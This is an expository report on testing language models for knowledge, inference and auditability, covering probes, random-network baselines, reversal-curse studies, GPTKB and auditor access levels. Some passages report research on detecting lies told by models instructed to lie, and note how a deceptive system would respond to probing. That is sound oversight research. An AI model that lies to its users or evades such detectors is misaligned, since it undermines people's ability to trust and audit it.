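# Testing language models for verifiable knowledge, logical inference and auditable output

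## The three properties and what counts as a test of them

A language model is a computer program that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots produce their answers by repeating that computation, one word at a time. Critics say that language models hold no knowledge that anyone can inspect, that they draw no logical inferences, and that nobody can audit how they produce an answer. These three claims are factual, so researchers can test them.

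In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) set out what the critics want instead. They list sixteen capabilities that an AI should have before people trust it where mistakes have serious consequences, and two of these directly address the complaints. Under "explanation", a user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get ever more basic answers, down to first principles and given facts, with a known source for every fact and rule of thumb along the way. Lenat and Marcus admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard outside science and grave decisions. Under "deduction", a system should draw the conclusions that people draw from the same premises. For example, given that countries have borders and that Andorra is a country, it should conclude that Andorra has borders.

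They also describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. It gave a reference with a real journal and real authors, but the article did not exist. This was a 2023 chatbot, but the demand for sources applies regardless of how often newer models make the same mistake.

*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a language model outputs a falsehood, there is no knowledge base or reasoning trace that an engineer could open and correct. According to the paper, the error is spread over millions of numbers, and any explanation the model offers is a rationalisation after the fact. The claim about the knowledge base is literally true, because a language model contains no list of sentences marked as true. Whether it contains something that serves the same function is a separate question, and asking it properly requires some understanding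 of how the model works.

### How a language model produces a word

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show how a language model processes text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier words to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. The numbers at a given layer and word position are the model's activations for that text.

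After the last layer, the program uses only the list at the final word to give every possible next token a probability. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Another set of numbers, the weights, determines what each layer does to the lists of activations passing through it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one text to the next. During training, developers feed the model the opening of a real passage and adjust the weights slightly so that the word that came next would get a higher probability. They repeat this over a very large amount of text, then adjust the weights further to make answers that human raters prefer more likely.

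The program does not look up a record stating that New Orleans is in Louisiana at any point in this process. Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with critics who conclude that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. They think this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some matters because doing so helps. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply does not show that any model does so, but it rebuts the argument for ruling out that possibility without examining the models.

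### Cyc and the price of an explicit record

Lenat and Marcus's model of good behaviour is Cyc, which Lenat worked on for four decades. Cyc has a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules in a logical language, and an inference engine, which combines them to derive new statements. Its staff spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of assertions by hand.

Suppose Cyc is asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its engine has rules such as "people love their children", "a daughter is a child of her parent" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The engine assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines rules and facts two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the person is smiling. Cyc can answer "Why?" with this chain of steps and give the source of each fact and rule in it. Because the chain is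 a record of the process, the explanation matches how Cyc reached its answer.

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that the record has limits. Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default (some parents do not love their children), so the chain is a strong argument but not a proof. Longer chains are less reliable. If ten independent steps each hold 95% of the time, all ten will hold only about 60% of the time. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle derive anything derivable, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad enough and that chatbots handle English better, so they recommend combining the two approaches.

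Nirenburg and colleagues have tried one such combination. Their rule-based system holds about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses, and a language model proposes new entries for the system to check against its existing definitions. They tested it on only one short text, about replacing a fuse on a ship, which yielded nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, and they did not measure accuracy at scale. Anyone can inspect the finished entries, but the process that produced them is as hard to audit as before. The language model handled every step, and Nirenburg and colleagues call their own account of those steps a reconstruction, which may not match what the model computed.

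### What each property would mean for Andorra

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Andorra has borders, and the model outputs "yes".

The model knows, in this sense, that Andorra is a country if an internal state encodes that fact, an observer can read the fact out of the state, and the model uses the state to produce its output. Such a state is called a knowledge representation. Correctly answering "yes" when asked whether Andorra is a country is only weak evidence of one, because a model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would do equally well.

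For inference, the model must also reach "yes" from the two premises, by a rule that would work equally well on other premises of the same form: all A are B, x is an A, so x is B. Andorra is a poor test of this because plenty of published text mentions its borders with France and Spain, so the model could have stored the conclusion. Replacing Andorra with an invented country removes this shortcut, because no training text states the conclusion. In Cyc, one could look up whether "Andorra has borders" had been entered or derived.

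"Auditable" covers three different questions. An auditor may ask which reasons produced the answer. For example, if the model answers "yes" and writes "because Andorra is a country", the auditor may want to know whether that premise affected the answer. The auditor may also ask which documents supplied the premise, whether during training or through a search at the time of the question. The third question is which computation ran, including the version of the weights, the settings and the full input, with any instructions hidden from the user.

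It is possible to answer one of these questions well and have no answer to the others. An operator could log a computation perfectly and reproduce its output exactly without knowing why the model produced it. A model could cite a real encyclopaedia entry that played no part in its answer. Cyc's trace covers both reasons and sources, and people used to such systems tend to expect a single audit trail, but for a language model each question needs separate evidence.

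### When an internal state counts as a belief

The phrase "carries a fact" is still vague. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria cover more than knowledge, because beliefs can be false, but a state that failed them badly would be a poor candidate for either belief or knowledge.

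Accuracy means that what an observer reads out of the state is mostly true on subjects the model ought to have got right. This is hard to test because researchers can check it only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, that Azaria and Mitchell had built to tell true sentences from false ones. The original test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance, so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

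A coherence test would have exposed the fault. If the state marks "Andorra has borders" as true, it should mark "Andorra has no borders" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change how it is marked. A researcher can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system will not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone is too weak a criterion, since a state that marked sentences by what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

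Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects, such as borders and arithmetic. Without it, an observer could not trust a reading on a question whose answer was unknown, where a reading would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence that models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated sentences about the same cities. Uniformity is the most pragmatic of the four criteria, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. A model might track truth piecemeal, in a way that present methods cannot follow.

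The last criterion, use, requires the state to help determine the output. If an experimenter alters the state that marks Andorra as a country and the model's answers about Andorra get worse in the expected way, the model was probably relying on that state. It is hard to know what change to expect, because a deceptive system also does better with true beliefs, and altering them would change its answers in a different direction from an honest system's.

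### What an auditor is able to see

Three of these criteria require reading activations and the fourth, use, usually requires changing them, so the tests an auditor can run depend on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example the probabilities of each word or some activations. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model.

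"Grey-box" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to everything around the model (logs, hidden instructions, the document stores that the model searches, and records of the tools it called) but not to the weights. An auditor with this access could find out which web page supplied a claim about Andorra but could not run a probe, whereas Charnock's grey-box auditor might be able to run a probe but have no logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids the confusion by putting training data, source code, logs and internal documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The separation makes sense because an auditor cannot determine from the weights alone which document a fact came from.

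Outside researchers mostly have black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while developers' own teams may see everything. Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone examine those models. Time can also be limited. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Access has since widened in some cases. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

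*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor on three tasks. Access to internals added little when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, since that property concerns outputs and the auditor mainly needs more of them. The next task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had.

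The task closest to this report's subject was detecting lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 across the models. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised scores by 0.13 on average, and each earlier layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 examples gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 examples without it.

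More access to the model improved the detectors' scores on the original test but did not produce a general lie detector. The detectors had been trained on models instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, a drop that could not be seen from the original test alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to pick up traces of the instruction.

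### Baselines and controls

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in neural networks. Probes trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, told favourable from unfavourable film reviews far better than guessing at every layer. The experimenters then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing from any text. They could not statistically distinguish the real model from the random ones at any layer.

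The comparison uses a simple formula. If B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the real model, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real model. With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five copies match the real model, p is 6/101, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

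Random networks can score so well because they receive the words as input, and much of the information in those words survives random layers. A probe that finds "is a country" in the activations for "Andorra is a country" may be detecting little more than the word "country". The right baseline is therefore the score the test would return if the model had contributed nothing, which is often far higher than the score from guessing. Some results survive this stricter comparison. In a test on place names, a different model's later layers encoded latitude and longitude clearly better than copies with randomised layers did, although the raw word lists already held a good part of that information.

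A test also needs a case known to fail and a case known to pass. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), a study of medical AI, uses unrelated pairs of causes and outcomes to count how often the method reports an effect that is not there, and well-established effects to check that the method recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) uses noise as the case known to fail. An AI agent analysed 11 datasets, and its "yes" counted only if it behaved differently when given noise instead of real data. Only five datasets passed both of the study's checks.

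People forget the known pass, a system known to have the property being tested, more often than the known fail. Without a known pass, a test that finds no inference in a language model means little, because the test may be unable to detect inference in any system. A small rule engine in the style of Cyc would serve as the known pass for a test of a system's reasons, because its true reasons are on record. For a test of knowledge, an experimenter can train an invented fact into a model and check whether the test detects it.

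Passing a full set of controls does not prove the claim being tested. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports cases in which a method passed its acceptance test but the scientific conclusion was still wrong or undecided. In one case, a similarity measure accepted an incorrect mapping. Similarly, a probe that scores higher on the trained model than on every random network shows that training put the information there, but not that the model uses it when answering a question about Andorra.

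## Testing knowledge by asking questions

The easiest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it, which requires only black-box access. The strength of the evidence depends on the questions, and one correct answer is weak evidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording of a question correctly, and its errors on different wordings are independent. Its chance of answering all five of five wordings correctly is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. In practice, errors tend to cluster on the same facts, so the real figure usually lies between 59% and 90%. Rewording also helps rule out lucky guesses, because a model that guesses at random each time will get one yes-or-no question right half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time.

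### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3. They had a language model write paraphrases, threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those whose meaning had shifted. Human annotators then compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and confirmed that 92–98% of the pairs had exactly the same meaning. The researchers also switched off random sampling, so any change in the answer had to come from the change in wording.

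Rewording the questions hardly changed average scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% when the experimenters took its most common result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) across all wordings. The two scores were close because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. The most common result differed from the result on the original wording for 14% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 had at least two different results on 30% of them.

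A larger study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It made 104 statistical comparisons between questions that closely followed a source text and more natural rewordings, and found no significant effect of phrasing. However, it compared whole distributions of scores, which can match even when the scores on many individual questions change. The instability that Faghih and colleagues found is more relevant to an auditor interested in one particular fact.

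Consistent answers can also be wrong, so *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives a model +1 for a fact it gets right in both a short and a long answer, −1 for one it gets wrong in both, and 0 for one it gets right in only one of them.

### Negation and entailment

A negated question such as "Is Andorra without borders?" can detect a model that outputs "yes" to everything, which rewording the question cannot. An entailment test checks something that follows from the fact. For example, a model that places Andorra next to France should also place France next to Andorra.

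In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested entailment by training small models from scratch on invented families. The training text stated each relation both ways for some families ("A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A") and only one way for others. When asked "Who is the son of A?" about a family whose relations were stated only one way, the models gave the right name over 95% of the time under the best training conditions.

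Accuracy on these questions fell below 5% when the training text contained far more families. The models no longer memorized the individual families, but they applied the rule better than before when the premise appeared in the prompt. A model can therefore fail an entailment question because it lacks the premise, so the tester should ask about the premise separately.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on "A is B" often could not produce A when given B, which they called the reversal curse. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats an example in which GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When GPT-4 was asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it replied that it did not have that information.

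The reverse question has to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms in a statement does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Andorra is a country" does not imply that any given country is Andorra.

Current models do much better, though a gap remains. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as "encoded" if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name, or a question about it in that same context. They counted it as "known" only if the model usually answered four questions correctly, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall at least a quarter of them when they had to answer immediately.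 Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it write out its reasoning first narrowed the gap between directions from nine points to two.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. Another possible explanation is that the models used only the forward link. Asked which of four bands played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, a model could recall where each band first played and pick the match. Written reasoning might help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

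Tests that use Wikipedia facts also can't establish which facts the model read in only one direction, since other web pages may state the same fact in the opposite order. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, removed that possibility by using invented facts. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the rest in only one. Models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, still scored close to 0% on the missing reversals. Training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to fill in blanked-out words raised its score to 45% on facts about fictional celebrities, but the score fell back to zero if the blanks never covered the name that the reverse question asks for. The model's activations suggested that it had stored the two directions as separate entries.

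Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, likewise raised a small model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to about 50% by changing its training data. These experiments provide little direct evidence about the largest models, but they suggest that much of the improvement since GPT-4 comes from data that states facts in both directions, and from written reasoning.

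### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that when a model is trained on web data, both its right and wrong answers are hard to interpret. If it correctly answers "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?", it may have memorized the answer rather than worked it out. If it answers incorrectly, it may not know his birth year, may not know what "odd" means, or may know both and fail to combine them.

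To separate these cases, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of up to 20 million invented people. One is Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. They trained the models on everyone's biography, but on practice questions and answers about only some of the people. They then tested the models with questions about the others. The models could not copy a correct answer from the practice answers, and the practice had shown them what kind of answer to give.

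In companion work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models that had stored a biography often could not answer even direct questions about it, such as where Anya was born, unless the training text described each person in several ways, with the facts in varying order.

Even then, models could use the facts only in limited ways. Some gave a full birth date correctly but struggled when asked for the year alone. Models that could state everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy could not say whether the month was even-numbered, despite 25,000 practice examples, unless they wrote out the month first. Models could identify a person from their details virtually 0% of the time if the training text always put the name first, whatever their size or training method.

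Allen-Zhu and Li found similar patterns in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave the birthdays of 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but could name only 42% of them from a birth date, birthplace and occupation. The second task would be hard for most people too, which may explain some of the drop. A test with four-character Chinese idioms is fairer, because many high-school graduates in China can supply any missing character. GPT-4 supplied the last character 90.6% of the time and the first only 17.6%.

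GPT-5 scored 74% on reverse questions, so Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that language models cannot serve as databases is too strong for current products. It may still hold for a fact that appears in a model's training data in only one order.

### GPTKB: turning answers into a knowledge base

All these tests start from questions that somebody thought to ask, but GPTKB, a project led from TU Dresden, has the model supply the subjects. The program starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and asks the model for facts about him as triples (subject, relation, object). Any person, place or thing named as an object becomes the subject of a new request, and the process repeats. The result is an explicit list of statements that anyone can search, rather like Cyc's, but a language model wrote it in weeks.

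The first run, on GPT-4o-mini, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). The two later versions used stronger models.

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of queries | $14,136 | $6,992 |
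| True, in an automated check of 1,000 triples | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| False, in the same check | 19.5% | 0.5% |

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for v1.5, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports those for 2.0. Human checkers found 94.5% of a set of 200 triples from 2.0 to be true.

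Part of this improvement came from extra information given to the automated judge rather than from the model. Version 2.0 attaches a short description to each entity, so that the city of Munich and the film *Munich* get separate entries, and the judge could read those descriptions. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without them, the share the judge marked true fell to 80%, much closer to the older version's 75.5%.

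Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked v1.5 for consistency. If A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse, but only 16% of the spouse statements and 23% of the sibling statements appeared in both directions. A missing statement is not a contradiction, so they asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no name 13% of the time, and otherwise made up an answer. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. But their question required the model to retrieve a name, so the reversal curse could equally explain the result. A test of symmetry would state that A is married to B and then ask whether B is married to A.

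Other inconsistencies come from the extraction. GPTKB 2.0 listed 365 members of the eurozone when it identified entities by name alone, and 30 after it merged different names for the same entity. The true number is 21.

GPTKB also misses some of what a model knows. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), which presents a tool for building such knowledge bases on any topic, calls the result a lower bound on the model's knowledge because the wording of the request affects the output. The same Gemma 4 model produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

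GPTKB partly answers the complaint that a language model has no knowledge base to inspect. Anyone can look up an entry and find an error, such as GPT-6-Luna's incorrect placement of the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base. But correcting the entry doesn't change the model.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

Treating contradictions as failures assumes that a model ought to avoid them. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether standards of rationality apply to models. These standards make it irrational for a person to hold contradictory beliefs, but they do not apply to objects such as toasters.

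The argument that language models, like toasters, have no beliefs is based on how they are trained. A model that has only learned to predict text does its job well if its predictions match that text. Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so contradictory answers may be a sign of successful training. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would not show that a model has beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a false internal state in such a model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.

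Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models trained only to predict text. They think it fails for models that developers have trained further to give truthful answers, because that training makes truth part of the purpose of the models' internal states. Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a model with that purpose should avoid holding both. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to truth itself.

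They extend the argument to degrees of belief. To measure how strongly a model believes a statement p, ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and of disagreeing, ds(p). The strength of belief, or credence, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model assigns a probability of 72% to agreeing that Andorra has borders, 8% to disagreeing and 20% to evasive replies, its credence that Andorra has borders, excluding the evasive replies, is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Its credence that Andorra has no borders should then be 0.1. If that credence is 0.4 instead, the two are incoherent.

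The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whether the claims are true or false, so a system that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Inaccuracy here is the sum of each credence's squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a system has credence 0.9 that Andorra has borders and 0.4 that it does not. Its penalty is 0.17 if Andorra has borders and 1.17 if it does not. The coherent pair 0.75 and 0.25 gets 0.125 and 1.125, which is better in both cases.

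Unlike Herrmann and Levinstein, who make coherence part of what qualifies an internal state as a belief, Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition, so a model can have incoherent beliefs and be irrational for having them. They admit that a chatbot's contradictions are hard to interpret, because they may reflect either a failure of rationality or faithful learning from contradictory text. Their remedy is to train models on text in which the experimenters control the degree of contradiction.

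An auditor can use consistency tests without settling this dispute. If a model affirms both a statement and its negation, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not the model has violated a norm.

### What right and wrong answers leave open

A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact or that the question is flawed. Calderon and colleagues began with 5,000 candidate facts and dropped any fact if one of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers, which left fewer than half.

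The model may also decline to answer, so raw scores partly measure willingness to answer. On part of SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 39% of questions correctly and GPT-4o only 21%. But GPT-4o left 54% unanswered, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1, and each model was right on about 45% of the questions it attempted. This does not show that the two are equally knowledgeable, because GPT-4o may have skipped the harder questions.

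Getting a model to answer more often does not necessarily uncover hidden knowledge. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each question before answering, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 51% to 19%. Correct answers rose by only 3 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 29. Some models do hold answers they do not give, but persistent questioning is not enough to find them.

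A right answer may be only a memorised string. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, had memorised birth dates but could not reliably extract the year from them. Calderon and colleagues designed their test for encoded facts to accept such strings, so a model can pass it by continuing a Wikipedia passage word for word. They therefore count a fact as known only when the model can also answer questions about it outside that passage, and in both directions.

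## Reading knowledge from a model's activations

When a model answers a question wrongly, rewording the question may never reveal whether the model holds the fact. A researcher with white-box access can look for the fact in the activations, usually with a probe. Most probes for truth are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A linear probe can therefore do very little computation beyond what the model has already done.

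### How a linear probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They fed 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. At every layer they recorded the activations at the closing full stop, because by then attention can have carried over information from every earlier word. Each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.

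They then subtracted the average list for the training statements from each recording. If h is the result for one statement, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and σ turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w, not the language model, so that p rises for true statements and falls for false ones. Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 statements for training and kept 478 for testing.

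For example, if each list had two numbers instead of 4,096, training might produce w = (0.9, −0.3). A statement with h = (2, 1) then gets a total of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82 and the probe classes it as true. A statement with h = (−1, 2) gets −0.9 − 0.6 = −1.5, so p is about 0.18. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get a higher p. If the arrow separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

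### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from its own training examples, so it can score well with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing the model had learned about grammar could help, so the probe could do well only by memorising which word had which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

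selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, a selectivity of 25 points. A larger probe might get 96% and 92%, a selectivity of only 4. Its higher score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model, because the probe can memorise most of the control task too. Hewitt and Liang found a similar reversal in ELMo, an older language model, where probes on the first layer labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second but were much less selective.

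An experimenter could adapt the control to truth by giving each city a random label, applying it to every statement about that city, and testing the probe on new statements about the same cities. A probe that predicts these labels nearly as well as it predicts truth may only be detecting which city a statement is about.

Selectivity measures what the probe can memorise. Testing whether the model's training made any difference requires a separate comparison with randomised networks, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A probe can pass both checks and still track a property that only coincides with truth in the test sentences.

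### Mácha's thesis

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that language models have no internal representation of propositions as true or false. A proposition is roughly what a sentence asserts, but Mácha also requires it to be a discrete unit that can combine with others and has a definite truth value or probability. An engineer must be able to find and change it independently of other propositions. Something in the model's training or design, or a curated source of facts, must also tie it to a state of affairs that people can check.

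Mácha argues that a system has to represent truth to avoid hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods. To represent truth, it has to represent propositions, since these are what can be true or false. He thinks that language models represent meaning only at the level of tokens, so better training data would not stop them from hallucinating. He cites experiments in which correcting one fact damaged others. When De Cao and colleagues corrected a model's answer for the capital of Namibia to Windhoek, the model became less likely to output "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. In a system with a separate entry for each fact, such as Cyc, the correction would not have changed the entry for Russia.

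The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested looking for propositions in a model's middle layers. Mácha replies that this plays down how common hallucination is, and that later corrections to the model would disturb any propositions there.

Probes can test part of the thesis. If models represented meaning only token by token, no direction in their activations should separate true sentences from false ones when a word such as "not" can reverse whether a sentence is true.

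### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of statements of increasing difficulty. They tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion weights, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France | Early to middle |
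| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late |
| Two counts over six cities | Of six listed cities, 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late |
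| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |

They scored each probe on the scale Goyal and colleagues used for lie detectors, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe gives every false statement a higher p than every true one.

Probes trained on single facts scored almost 1 on new single facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes scored about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. They rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as less likely to be true than "The city of Paris is not in France". A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would make these errors. It would be detecting real geographical knowledge in the form of an association between two names, which is roughly what we would expect on Mácha's view.

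The errors disappeared in the middle layers, where probes trained on plain statements also sorted negated ones correctly. To trace the change, Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the stable direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the stable direction was dominant. Bürger and colleagues had earlier examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, but that result now appears to reflect a transition between the two directions.

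By the middle layers, the model has combined the city, the country and the word "not" into a representation that tracks whether the whole sentence is true. Probes trained on one subject also work on some others. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on the one-fact, negated and two-fact statements about cities.

Probes trained on simpler statements did not carry over to harder ones. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, while one trained on five scored 0.82. The two-city version allows a shortcut, since the model only has to compare two separate facts, and its results resembled those for simple facts. Performance began to fall at lists of three. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

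Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions fail when the model has to keep track of intermediate results, but they did not examine the models' own answers. If a model this small cannot check three operations without writing them out, its activations may not represent whether the statement is true, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected the results.

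The truth directions also changed with the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a probe fitted to bare statements will work while a chatbot is answering questions.

These results count against the claim that models represent meaning only at the level of tokens, but much of Mácha's thesis is consistent with them. A truth direction is a single feature shared by many statements, so it provides no separate entry for "Paris is in France" that an engineer could find and change. It also varies with layer, task and prompt, which falls well short of the uniformity Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. However, Mácha's definition is stricter than a knowledge test needs, because a model could use a fact carried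 by a state that isn't a discrete unit.

His explanation of hallucination is more open to challenge. It assumes that when a model outputs a falsehood, it has no representation of the truth that could have prevented the error, and there is evidence that this is not always the case.

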